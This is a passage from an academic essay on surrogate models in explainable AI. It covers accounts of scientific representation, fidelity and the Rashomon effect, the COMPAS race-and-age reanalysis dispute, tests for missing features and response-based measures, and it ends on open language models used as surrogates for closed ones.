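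Someone who cares only about behaviour can set the three mechanism weights, ρ, β and δ, to zero. For a classifier, the attributes can be the pairs of an input and its label. If g and f agree on a share A of N inputs, they have AN pairs in common, and each disagreement leaves one pair that only g has and one that only f has. The formula becomes

S = N[θA − (α + γ)(1 − A)].

The score now depends only on the two models' agreement rate, so it measures only functional similarity. Surrogates with the same agreement rate get the same score, no matter how differently they work inside.

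In what Weisberg calls how-possibly modelling, the goal is to find a plausible mechanism that reproduces the target's attributes, whether or not the target has that mechanism. Schelling offered his model in this spirit. Such a model's score is the number of attributes it shares with the target divided by the number of attributes it has. For the classifier, that is AN/N, or A, the ordinary agreement rate. Scoring a surrogate by its agreement rate therefore treats it as a how-possibly model, because the rate measures how well one procedure reproduces the target's answers but not whether the target uses that procedure.

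Restoring the mechanism weights brings back a version of Goodman's problem. Weisberg also gives a ratio, the number of shared features divided by the total number of features found in either model. Suppose a tree with 15 questions agrees with a network on 90 of 100 inputs and shares no internal steps with it. If the analyst describes the network's mechanism as 50 units, the ratio is 90/(90 + 10 + 10 + 15 + 50) = 0.51. If the analyst lists 10,000 adjustable numbers instead, the ratio falls to 0.009, although neither model has changed. Weisberg leaves the choice of features to context and scientific practice, and admits that reasonable people may disagree about what to weight where background theory is weak. It is clearly weak for neural networks, because there is no settled way to divide one into meaningful parts.

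*Getting Serious about Shared Features* (Khosrowi 2018) asks what it means to share a feature. If shared features must be identical, a surrogate that returns a probability of 0.49 where its target returns 0.51 shares nothing with it on that input. If they need only be close, someone has to choose a tolerance. Khosrowi recommends using different relations for different kinds of feature. For surrogates, identity is suitable for labels and closeness for probabilities, and a report of fidelity should state the tolerance.

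### Direction and error

Mauricio Suárez, like Goodman before him, objected that similarity is symmetric but representation is not. If a tree agrees with a network on 94% of inputs, the network also agrees with the tree on 94%, but only the tree is a model of the other. Some measures, such as R², do change when the models are swapped, and Weisberg's formula can too if it penalises the surrogate's extra features more than the target's. Tversky wanted an asymmetric measure because people in his experiments judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. But unequal scores do not determine which model represents the other, since both scores can be high. Every model is also perfectly similar to itself without being its own surrogate.

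Suárez also objected that defining representation as similarity rules out misrepresentation. In the diabetes study, the rule list matched the forest's answers to only three of the four questions that Bastani and colleagues checked, so as an account of the forest, it was wrong about the fourth. If a model could represent only the features it shares with its target, the rule list would not have represented the forest's fourth answer, and so could not have been wrong about it.

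Defenders of the similarity view can answer both objections by bringing in the user. In a version that Nguyen and Frigg develop from Giere's work, a model represents its target if someone proposes that the two are similar in certain respects. The proposal runs in one direction, because the analyst offers the tree as an account of the network. It can also be false, so misrepresentation is possible. Actual similarity then affects only how accurate the representation is, which is what fidelity scores help assess. A surrogate with a low score is still a surrogate, though a bad one, and a high score does not make two separately trained networks surrogates for each other.

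Nguyen and Frigg doubt that similarity accounts for every accurate representation. A shipbuilder who wants a 1:100 model to make the same pattern of waves as the ship has to tow it at a tenth of the ship's speed, because the speed scales with the square root of the length. The builder uses this conversion rule to learn about the ship from a model moving at a different speed. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, uses James Nguyen's example of a colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama. A viewer who knows to reverse the colours can learn as much from it as from a normal print.

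A similar case among surrogates is a decision tree that gives the opposite answer to a yes-or-no network on every input. Its agreement rate with the network is zero, yet anyone who knows to reverse its answers can predict the network perfectly. A defender of similarity can answer this case better than the case of the ship, because "run the tree and reverse the answer" is itself a function from inputs to labels, and it agrees with the network on every input. When a conversion rule acts only on outputs, the analyst can treat it as part of the surrogate and measure fidelity as usual.

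### Representation as a licence to infer

On Suárez's own inferential conception, a model represents a target if two conditions hold. The model's "representational force" must point to the target, which a user can bring about by stipulating what the model stands for. The model must also allow competent and informed people to draw specific inferences about the target. This account makes surrogative reasoning, which similarity was supposed to explain, part of what representation is. It also allows a model to misrepresent its target, because the inferences may be false.

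Surrogates can meet this standard easily. If an analyst presents the classifier that answers "no" to every transaction as a model of the bank's fraud model, a competent reader can infer that the fraud model will pass any given transaction. That inference is specific, so the classifier represents the fraud model, but it does so badly because the inference is false for every transaction the fraud model flags.

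Critics found the account too thin. Gabriele Contessa complained that it makes successful inference from a model as mysterious as soothsaying, and Anjan Chakravartty argued that only some real similarity could explain such success. Suárez intends the account to be thin, and compares representation with truth, which some philosophers think has no general theory. Nguyen and Frigg answer that even if nothing more is true of all models, one can still ask what supports the inferences from a particular one.

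For a surrogate, there is usually a reason to expect that inferences about the network will be true, at least for inputs similar to those tested: the analyst fitted the tree to the network's own outputs and then compared the two on further inputs. But this reason is a fact about how the two models are related, and Suárez's conditions do not mention it.

A stricter version of the inferential account makes such reasons part of the definition. Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* describes a proposal by Kareem Khalifa and colleagues that a model represents its target only if scientists have justified the inferences from one to the other. For a surrogate tree, this would roughly require that a user can derive an answer by following a branch, that each question in the tree stands for an identifiable input of the network, and that the tree bears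 on what the user wants to know. The analyst would also need a sound method for collecting the network's outputs and setting the thresholds, and no known evidence could undercut the result. Justified inferences can still be false, so this version also allows for error, but a surrogate that nobody has checked would represent nothing.

Kieval warns that surrogative inference becomes a trivial idea if it covers every inference from a model's output to a conclusion about its target. The warning is about neural networks as models of nature, but it also helps distinguish two kinds of surrogate. A distilled student network supports only this basic kind of inference, where the student outputs "yes" and we conclude that the teacher probably does too. Someone who reads a decision tree can infer more, such as which other applicants would get the same answer and what they have in common.

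### Surrogates as tools for using the target

Páez applies these ideas to simple surrogates, such as rule lists and small decision trees. On this account, a surrogate is a model of the target because its developer intends it to be one, and it is valuable because it helps particular people use and manipulate the target model. Páez also requires that the surrogate approximate the target's performance reasonably well and that user studies show people can understand it. Developers often skip such studies. Páez cites a survey by Mark Keane and colleagues in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating one popular type of explanation included them.

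"Performance" can mean accuracy or agreement with another model, and one of Páez's examples shows the difference. Jongbin Jung and colleagues built a checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial. It uses only age and previous failures to appear in court, but it did as well as random forests with 64 features on data from 165,000 cases. They fitted the checklist to court records rather than to a forest's decisions, so it could replace a forest in court, but it is not a model of one.

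The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system. The computational level is what the system computes, the algorithmic level is the steps it follows, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. A child who looks up seven times eight and a child who adds eight sevens perform the same computation with different algorithms. According to Páez, a surrogate gives information about its target only at the computational level. A decision tree can therefore show which combinations of age and cholesterol a network labels high-risk, but not how the network arrives at the label.

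One of Páez's arguments against defining representation by shared structure is the Rashomon effect, in which many surrogates can fit a model equally well while using different features and weights. For example, the trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a single forest differed in about a third of their questions. Páez holds that there is no known ground truth to choose between such surrogates. Matching outputs therefore do not single out one structure, but some structures may still be closer to the target than others. Someone with access to a forest's trees or a network's weights can test which surrogate comes closer, though Páez's conclusion holds for a user who sees only outputs.

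According to Páez, how good an approximation has to be depends on who is using it. A patient wants to know which habits to change to lower a risk score, a developer wants to find faults, and an examiner wants to know whether the model uses unlawful criteria. In support, Páez cites Angela Potochnik's 2017 book on idealizations, the deliberate falsehoods that scientists build into models. Morgan's review of the book, *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, explains that Potochnik thinks an idealization must be "functionally similar" to what it stands for. For example, biologists who study natural selection often assume an infinite population, which removes the effects of chance. A large real population behaves enough like an infinite one for that purpose, but the assumption is useless for studying chance.

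"Functional" here refers to the purpose that a representation serves. The functional similarity of two models does not depend on anyone's purpose, so a surrogate can be functionally similar to a model and still fail to serve a particular purpose. Suppose a tree agrees with a lender's network on 98% of applications but leaves out the applicant's postcode, which changes the network's decision in the other 2%. The tree may serve most applicants well enough, but it would mislead an examiner looking for discrimination against certain districts, even though its fidelity score is the same in both cases. Páez borrows only the dependence on purpose from Potochnik, and denies that surrogates are idealizations in either of the two standard senses.

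Tarja Knuuttila raises a difficulty for every account that rests on use. If representation depends on the user's goals and activities and not on properties of the model and its target, she writes, "not much is established about how we can learn from models". Páez quotes this and answers that people learn from a surrogate because it lets them use the target successfully. That leaves open why some surrogates allow successful use and others do not. Two equally readable trees could be built for the same applicants with the same intentions, yet one might match the lender's network and the other not. Only applicants who follow the matching tree will predict the network's decisions correctly. Since the users, their goals and the ease of reading are the same, the difference must lie in how each tree is related to the network.

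Páez's first condition, approximating the target's performance, supplies that relation. But it is a similarity between the two models' outputs, and Páez says that this kind of relation cannot by itself account for a surrogate's value. The account still holds if the user's purpose determines which similarities matter and the two models determine whether they exist. Potochnik makes the same division in *Idealization and Many Aims*. The aims of an investigation determine which falsehoods are acceptable and which causal pattern is of interest, but people understand a phenomenon only if it really exhibits that pattern. Knuuttila's objection therefore defeats the view that use is enough, but not a view that combines use with functional similarity.

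### Agreement with the whole record

In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) require much closer agreement than Páez does. They treat a surrogate as a theory of its target and base their proposal on constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a good scientific theory has to fit what people can observe but need not be true about what they cannot. A surrogate is adequate only if it reproduces every recorded output of the target. The people who maintain it must revise it whenever a new observation conflicts with it, and must document how they do so. Müller, Toborek and colleagues make no claims about the target's hidden reasoning.

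Müller and colleagues tried this on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three age classes from seven measurements. Their surrogate is a set of boxes, each with one label and defined by ranges of up to three measurements. For each animal, LIME picks the measurements that most influenced the network's classification, and the algorithm places the animal in a box defined on those measurements. If the animal fits no box, the algorithm widens one or adds a new one. If it falls into a box with the wrong label, the algorithm dissolves that box and redistributes its contents. After 4,177 animals and 187 updates, 20 boxes reproduced all the network's classifications. The network classified only 64% of animals correctly in validation, so the boxes also reproduce many mistakes.

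The agreement was perfect, but to look up a new animal, a user first needs its LIME attributions, which take 5,000 further queries to the network. The boxes also cover 16 combinations of measurements, so at least 12 combinations have only one box and therefore one label. For those, the label is determined by LIME's choice of measurements, which LIME makes to explain the label the network has just given. The boxes therefore organise the network's past outputs but are a weak basis for predicting new ones without running it.

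The standard also covers only data already recorded, so a plain list of all 4,177 animals and their labels would satisfy it perfectly. Müller and colleagues exclude such a list on the practical grounds that a useful theory should be compact and readable. Van Fraassen's own standard is more demanding because it covers everything observable, including what no one has recorded.

Many surrogates can fit the same record of a network, so Müller and colleagues rule some out by recording LIME attributions as well as outputs. Other measurements of the network could do the same. Van Fraassen was cautious about things that nobody can observe, but a network's owner can read every intermediate value it computes. If the record included those values, a surrogate would also have to match some of the network's internal steps. Müller and colleagues' refusal to make claims about the network's hidden reasoning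 is therefore reasonable for an outsider who can only send queries, but harder to justify for the owner.

### A decision tree under five accounts

Suppose an analyst fits a decision tree to a lender's neural network and offers the tree to loan applicants as an explanation. The conditions the tree must meet to represent the network differ between accounts of representation.

| Account | What the tree must do | When the network's mechanism matters |
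|---|---|---|
| Giere | Resemble the network in the respects, and to the degree, that the analyst claims | When the claim includes it |
| Weisberg | Share enough of the features that the analyst lists and weights | When the mechanism weights are above zero |
| Suárez | Stand for the network by stipulation, and let competent readers draw specific inferences about it | When readers draw inferences about it |
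| Páez | Approximate the network's performance, and prove understandable in tests with applicants | Never, since the tree describes only what the network computes |
| Müller and colleagues | Reproduce every recorded decision, and change when a new one conflicts with it | Only as far as the record includes internal measurements |

For Giere and Weisberg, the second column describes an accurate tree. A tree that doesn't fit that description still represents the network if the analyst has put it forward as a model of the network. Suárez's conditions concern whether a tree represents the network, and its accuracy then depends on how many of the readers' inferences are true.

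The same tree can be acceptable under one of the last two accounts and unacceptable under the other. Suppose a tree has 16 leaves and matches 980 of 1,000 recorded decisions. Páez could accept it if applicants understand it and the 20 exceptions do not affect what they need to know. Müller and colleagues could not accept it without correcting the exceptions. If the exceptions are scattered, each needs its own leaf, and the corrected tree has at least 36 leaves. People in Bastani and colleagues' work began to struggle with trees of more than 32 leaves. Müller and colleagues accept this difficulty because they put adequacy before ease of use when the two conflict.

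## Can a surrogate give the same answers for different reasons?

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant owns a home (A) and whether they have buildings insurance (B). Half of all applicants own a home, and A and B have the same value for 95% of applicants. The target model f approves an application exactly when A is yes, while the surrogate g approves it exactly when B is yes.

| Owns home (A) | Insured (B) | Target's output | Surrogate's output | Share of applicants | Share if A and B were independent |
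|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | approve | approve | 47.5% | 25% |
| no | no | refuse | refuse | 47.5% | 25% |
| yes | no | approve | refuse | 2.5% | 25% |
| no | yes | refuse | approve | 2.5% | 25% |

The surrogate agrees with the target on 95% of applications, although the two models use different inputs. Changing A alone always changes the target's output and never the surrogate's, while changing B alone always changes only the surrogate's. A refused applicant who relied on the surrogate might buy insurance to get the loan, but the lender would still refuse. If A and B were independent and evenly split, agreement would fall to 50% and Cohen's κ would fall from 0.90 to 0, even though neither model had changed.

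Fidelity depends on the reference distribution. When inputs are correlated, ordinary data are a weak test of which input a model uses. Only applicants whose A and B differ provide any evidence, and a file of 1,000 applications contains about 50 of them. If A and B were always equal, no number of ordinary applications could distinguish f from g.

An analyst with both features would probably avoid the mistake here, because a surrogate that uses A matches the target every time. The mistake is more likely if A is missing from the analyst's data, since B is then the best substitute, or if the surrogate has the wrong form. For example, the target's output might fall steadily with age, while the surrogate can only separate people over 45 from everyone else. Any feature that varies with age within those two groups will then improve the fit, even if the target doesn't use it.

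### Same predictions, same reasoning?

Using a high-fidelity surrogate to explain how its target reasons requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this the Model Assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. It is one of three assumptions they find behind existing tests of whether explanations are faithful, and they consider all three nearly impossible to satisfy fully.

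The assumption holds in one direction. Models that use the same reasoning make the same predictions, at least when no chance is involved, because the same steps on the same input lead to the same output. If a surrogate's answers differ from the target's, its reasoning must also differ somewhere, so low fidelity is good evidence of a difference in reasoning.

The other half, that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning, is false. The lending models agree almost perfectly on ordinary applications, but for different reasons. If two models agree on every possible input, including combinations that never occur in practice, their outputs must depend on the inputs in the same way. But even then, they can compute those outputs through different steps, like the two children multiplying seven by eight.

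The false assumption that models making the same decisions must make them for the same reasons has also led to a questionable test of explanation methods, in which a method counts as unfaithful if it explains such models differently. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models that mimic another model's predictions but yield different explanations. But if one lender's model uses A and another's uses B, a good method should explain them differently, even if the two models agree on every application either lender has received.

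Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows the model's reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case, and cite a study in which even experts trusted explanations too readily. High-fidelity explanations have also misled users about which features matter.

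They recommend assessing degrees of faithfulness for a particular task or region of inputs, rather than judging a model "faithful or not". This is more realistic, but the lending surrogate shows that the fidelity score alone can't measure the degree of faithfulness.

### The Rashomon effect

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect", which Páez applies to surrogates, for different models that predict the same data about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Breiman pointed out that such models can assign very different importance to the same features, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recounts. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set of these models by a relative tolerance ε, which can be written as

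R(ε) = {m : L(m) ≤ (1 + ε) · L(m*)},

where L is the loss and m* is the best model found. With ε = 0.05, the set contains every model whose loss is at most 5% above the best.

Breiman was discussing models of the world, whose loss compares predictions with real outcomes. A surrogate's loss compares its outputs with the target model's, so the set contains surrogates of nearly equal fidelity. Two networks that predict loan defaults may use different features, so conflicting explanations of them can both be correct. But two surrogates of one network describe the same model, so if one uses only feature A and the other only feature B, at least one is wrong about what the network uses. Both are wrong if the network uses a third feature correlated with A and B.

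Some differences between decision trees are superficial. A tree that tests age and then cholesterol can give every patient the same label as one that tests them in the opposite order, even though, as Páez notes, changing a test near the top of a tree affects the whole tree. So the different tests in the trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted from one forest don't show how much those trees differed on the effect of any feature.

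*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) measures disagreement about features directly. It examines software packages that automatically train many models for a task, and defines the "explanation hackability" of a package. To calculate it, one finds the share of near-best models that rank each feature among their k most important, then subtracts the largest share from 1. Suppose age is among the top three features in 70 of 100 near-best models, and no other feature is in the top three of more models. Hackability is then 0.30, and a developer who wants to play down age can present one of the other 30 models with almost no loss of accuracy. A hackability of zero is only mildly reassuring, because it requires agreement on just one feature. All 100 models could rank age in their top three and still disagree about the other two.

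Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of model family. Earlier studies mostly compared several explanation methods on one model, or counted conflicting predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models whose predictions agree, and attributes their remaining disagreement about features to the hypothesis class, or model family, that each belongs to. Choosing to fit a tree instead of a weighted sum may therefore partly determine which features the explanation names.

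Common scores for explanations can miss these differences. Six of them compare an explanation with a fixed set of "true" feature weights. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) considers two models that make similar predictions but weight two features differently. The same explanation scores best for both models, so an explanation that correctly reports one model's unusual weights scores lower.

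Engineers who build emulators have the same problem. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, warn that teams usually choose an emulator for its accuracy alone, although equally accurate emulators can follow entirely different logic. A design decision may then rest on a quirk of the emulator. The paper therefore compares explanations across several emulators and against the original simulator, using simulations of a hybrid-electric aircraft and of urban segregation. The comparison with the simulator is the stronger check, because emulators fitted to the same runs can share a mistake. Unlike most auditors, engineers can choose which inputs to simulate, so they can vary A and B separately. This isn't possible with only records of past cases.

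Another response is to study the whole set instead of picking one member. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed model class reliance, which gives the range of a feature's importance across all the near-best models. If every near-best surrogate of a given type relies heavily on A, A is hard to replace. This doesn't prove that the target uses A, because the target may instead use a feature that is missing from the data.

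### Reconstructing COMPAS

The best-known dispute about a surrogate's features concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that courts across the United States have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe, now called equivant, has treated the calculation as a trade secret. The program turns a defendant's criminal record and questionnaire answers into a raw score, which it then converts to a score from 1 to 10. The questionnaire has 137 items, but most of them are not used to calculate the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*.

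In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida. Its reporters fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants, as described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The regression uses race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the defendant reoffended within two years to predict whether the defendant received a medium or high score (5 or more). The regression is a surrogate for COMPAS because the reporters fitted it to COMPAS's outputs.

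With the other inputs equal, being Black raised the log-odds of a higher score by 0.477. For a man aged 25 to 45 who had no prior offences, faced a felony charge and did not reoffend, this raises the probability from 18% to 26%, which is the 45% increase that ProPublica reported. In a similar regression for the program's separate violent crime score, the corresponding increase was 77%. The 0.477 coefficient has a smaller relative effect on someone who is already likely to score high. For a man under 25 with five prior offences, the probability rises from 76% to 83%, an increase of 10%. In its news story, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and gender.

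In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued that the regression handled age badly. It sorts defendants into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45) and ignores age differences within each group. To see how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score at each age. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, and everything else can only raise it. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier arrests and nothing else that adds risk. If such people exist at most ages, plotting the lowest scores against age shows the effect of age.

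Rudin and colleagues found that this edge is a curve, whereas the guide's formula would make it a straight line because it multiplies age by a fixed weight. The score for violent crime drops by 0.205 points a year until about age 22, by 0.070 until about 35, by 0.040 until about 48 and by 0.026 after that.

The curve affects conclusions about race because Black defendants in the Broward County data tend to be younger than white defendants, as Rudin and colleagues noted in a 2018 preprint of the article. Suppose the Black defendants in the under-25 group are 21 and the white defendants are 23. On the fitted curve, the Black defendants score 0.23 points higher for violence because of age alone. A regression that ignores age differences within the group can reproduce this gap only through another feature, and race is one of its features. Exact age then corresponds to A in the lending example,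 and race to B.

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve from each score and fitted four kinds of model to the remainder, with and without race. Including race reduced the error only slightly. For the general score, the typical error fell from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 for boosted trees. Every surrogate that used race had an alternative without it that was almost as accurate. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, but they call this a hypothesis because only the program's designers can check it.

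But a noticeable effect may reduce average error only slightly. Adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons (four kinds of model, each with two scores). If two groups of equal size differ by δ points, a model that ignores the difference has an extra mean squared error of δ²/4. If race were unrelated to the other inputs, the linear model's improvement would correspond to a gap of about 0.22 points. On the age curve for the general score, that gap is as large as the difference four years of age makes for a defendant in their twenties. If race is correlated with the other inputs, the same improvement implies a larger gap.

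The age curve is also uncertain. Rudin and colleagues fitted it to about 100 people for each score, and had no data on the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and substance abuse. Few 18-year-olds have much education or work experience. If even the lowest-scoring teenagers get extra points for this lack, part of the steep drop at young ages comes from those items rather than from age.

The missing items can also lead a surrogate to use race when COMPAS does not. Suppose COMPAS adds points for difficulty in finding a job, and Black defendants report this more often than white defendants of the same age and record. A surrogate without the job question would use race in its place. It would reproduce the difference in scores between the groups but attribute it to the wrong input. Changing only the race on a defendant's form would not change the COMPAS score, because the formula in Northpointe's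 guide has no term for race.

### The replies

Northpointe had rejected ProPublica's conclusion in 2016, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* also criticized the statistics. Northpointe objected, among other things, that the regression was misspecified (had the wrong form). ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the regression was meant to find out whether race was related to high scores after controlling for other factors. This defends a claim about a pattern in the scores, but the regression used only three age groups. Age differences within each group could produce some of that pattern, so the regression didn't isolate the effect of race.

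ProPublica got its most famous finding by counting cases directly from scores and court records, without using the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues dispute what the difference means, and point out that a model using only age would be just as unfair by this measure.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe responded to the reanalysis in 2020. They wrote that the formula in the guide was an informal description, and that discussing how the program transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), who quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that age does enter the score nonlinearly.

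To show that the age curve captured everything COMPAS does with age, Rudin and colleagues compared models of the remainder with and without age, and found almost the same errors. Jackson and Mendoza also objected to this test, using the same reasoning that Rudin and colleagues had used against ProPublica. Both models included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. The model without age could use that feature instead, so similar errors don't show that age no longer mattered. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the close relation between the two features may also make that effect hard to detect.

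Rudin and colleagues had counted charges and found that criminal history had surprisingly little influence on COMPAS scores. Northpointe also disclosed that COMPAS counts arrests, and when the researchers repeated their analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship appeared. An input can therefore look unimportant in a surrogate because the analyst recorded it differently from how the target's designers did.

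### Testing for missing features

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a way to check whether an auditor's data lack something important. It works with records of past scores and outcomes, and needs no queries to the black box. They train two transparent models on the same records. One, the student, learns to predict the risk scores, and the other learns to predict what people actually did. Both are sums of curves, one for each feature, with extra terms for pairs of features where needed:

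h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Because both models have the same form, an auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's to see where the scores differ from actual risk.

The test for missing features compares the two models' errors. If the black box uses a feature that helps predict outcomes but is missing from the records, both models will tend to be wrong about the same people, so their errors will be correlated. In the lending example, suppose that A is missing and homeowners repay more often. Both models have to use B, and the student's errors all fall among the 5% of applicants whose A and B differ. The outcome model also does worse on these applicants.

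Tan and colleagues first tested the student on scores whose inputs they knew. One score, for whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features each, the student recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features zero. For a Chicago police score, the student gave no importance to eight features, including race and sex, that the police said they did not use. The model of actual outcomes did give importance to those features. The mistake in the lending example did not occur here because the records contained the features that the scores used.

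The results for COMPAS were much worse. The student's predictions were typically off by about two points on the ten-point scale. A random forest did no better, so the student's simple form was probably not the main problem. Adding about 3,000 people to the training data lowered the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. The two models' errors were also correlated (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.13), while the correlations for three other risk scores were close to zero. Tan and colleagues concluded that ProPublica's data probably lack important inputs to COMPAS.

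Their student nevertheless assigned more risk to Black defendants and less to white defendants than the outcomes warranted. Its curve for age could bend freely, so ProPublica's use of three age groups can't be the only reason surrogates of COMPAS use race. Rudin and colleagues accept that the student probably had the right form, but argue that missing questionnaire answers could distort its curves for every other feature. The test by Tan and colleagues supports this argument, so we can't tell from their data whether the student's use of race reflects race itself, the job questions or something else.

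The test can give a false positive, because two models of the same form may fail on the same difficult cases even if no feature is missing. It also can't detect a missing feature that the black box uses but that doesn't help predict outcomes, or one that the available features replace completely. If A and B always coincided, for example, a student that used B would make no errors to correlate. An auditor who could query the lender's model could find out whether it used A or B by submitting just one application with A changed and B left alone. None of these researchers could query COMPAS this way.

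## Do models that agree on answers react alike when their inputs change?

Changing a single loan application can show whether a lender's model uses home ownership or insurance, even when hundreds of ordinary applications do not. More generally, we can test a surrogate g against a black-box model f by running both on an input x and a changed version x′. An ordinary fidelity score compares g(x) with f(x), whereas this test compares g(x) − g(x′) with f(x) − f(x′).

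A model's responses, meaning the changes in its output when its input changes, are usually harder to match than the outputs themselves. Changed inputs, such as a passage with a sentence missing, are rare in the reference distribution, so a good score on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that the surrogate will match the target on them. Responses also tend to be small, so errors that hardly matter for the outputs can be larger than the responses. Suppose the target's outputs have a standard deviation of 10 across inputs, and the surrogate's outputs differ from them by random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The squared correlation between the outputs, r², is 100/101, or 0.99. If removing a sentence changes the target's output with a standard deviation of only 1, the r² between the responses is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33, because the surrogate's response contains the errors of two runs, with a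 combined variance of 2.

The test is more lenient in one respect. A surrogate whose outputs are all 5 too high responds to every change exactly as its target does, because the extra 5 cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

For classifiers, *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) measures how often two models agree with each other on the labels of altered inputs as well as the originals. Comparing labels misses reactions too small to change a label, so most measures use numerical outputs.

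### Measuring responses

The simplest measure starts from leave-one-out attributions. The attribution of part i of an input is the change in output when someone removes that part:

aᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x without part i).

Attribution agreement is the squared correlation between the two models' attributions, taken over all parts of all inputs:

r² = Cov(a_f, a_g)² / (Var(a_f) · Var(a_g)).

Infidelity applies to explanations that give each input feature a weight. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues introduced it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). If someone subtracts I from the input, the weights φ predict that the output will fall by φ · I. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over changes drawn from a chosen distribution:

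INFD = E[(φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²].

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also describes infidelity as the discrepancy between predicted and observed changes in a model's output. For a linear surrogate g with coefficients φ, the predicted change under a perturbation I is φ · I = g(x) − g(x − I). Infidelity therefore compares how the surrogate and the black-box model respond to the same perturbation, whereas LIME's loss compares their outputs.

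Even for one classifier and one message, the weights with the lowest infidelity depend on which changes are tested. Suppose a classifier returns 1 only if a message contains both "free" and "prize". If a message contains both, removing either word or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. When each change removes one word, a weight of 1 on each word gives zero infidelity. When each change removes both words, a weight of 1/2 on each gives zero infidelity. If all three removals are equally likely, the best weights are 2/3 each, and the infidelity is 1/9.

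Engineers who study simulations often want to know how much an input matters over its whole range. For inputs that vary independently, they use Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs. The first-order index of input i measures its effect alone, and the total-effect index adds its interactions with other inputs:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f(x) | xᵢ]) / Var(f(x)),

Tᵢ = E[Var(f(x) | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(f(x)).

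Two models agree on sensitivity if the largest gap between their indices, such as maxᵢ |Tᵢ(f) − Tᵢ(g)|, is small. Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, proved that this gap is at most the surrogate's typical error divided by the standard deviation of the target's output. This bound equals √(1 − R²), where R² is the coefficient of determination, so an R² of 0.99 keeps every index within 0.1 of its true value. If the target ignores an input, that input's total effect in the surrogate is at most 1 − R², which is 0.01 in this example.

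Fidelity therefore limits disagreement about the effects of inputs, provided that researchers measure it on inputs that vary independently. The lending surrogate is consistent with this, because its R² drops to −1 when home ownership and insurance vary independently, and at that value the limit doesn't rule out any disagreement.

Two models with the same indices can still differ in their outputs or in how they respond to input changes. Panin gives the example of x₁ and sin(2πx₁), with x₁ uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both functions depend only on x₁, so their indices are identical, but their outputs differ. The indices also leave out the direction of a response, so x and −x have the same indices even though they react in opposite ways to every change in x.

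### Open language models as surrogates for closed ones

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta compared responses from eleven language models to learn when a finding about an open model also holds for a closed one. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All eleven have since been replaced by newer models. The team had full access to five of them and queried the other six through interfaces that return the log-probabilities of the most likely next words. It could not include the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose interfaces return no log-probabilities.

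Their main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it with "true" or "false". They summarised each answer by its log-odds:

ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x).

A model that gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 9% has log-odds of log 10, or about 2.3. This number also carries information about the model's internal state. A language model computes the log-probability of a word as z · u − C, where z is its final internal state, u is a fixed vector for that word, and C depends on the whole vocabulary. An outsider cannot work out C from a few log-probabilities, but it cancels in the difference:

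ℓ(x) = z · (u_true − u_false).

Two numbers from the interface therefore locate the internal state along one direction, the direction that separates the two answers.

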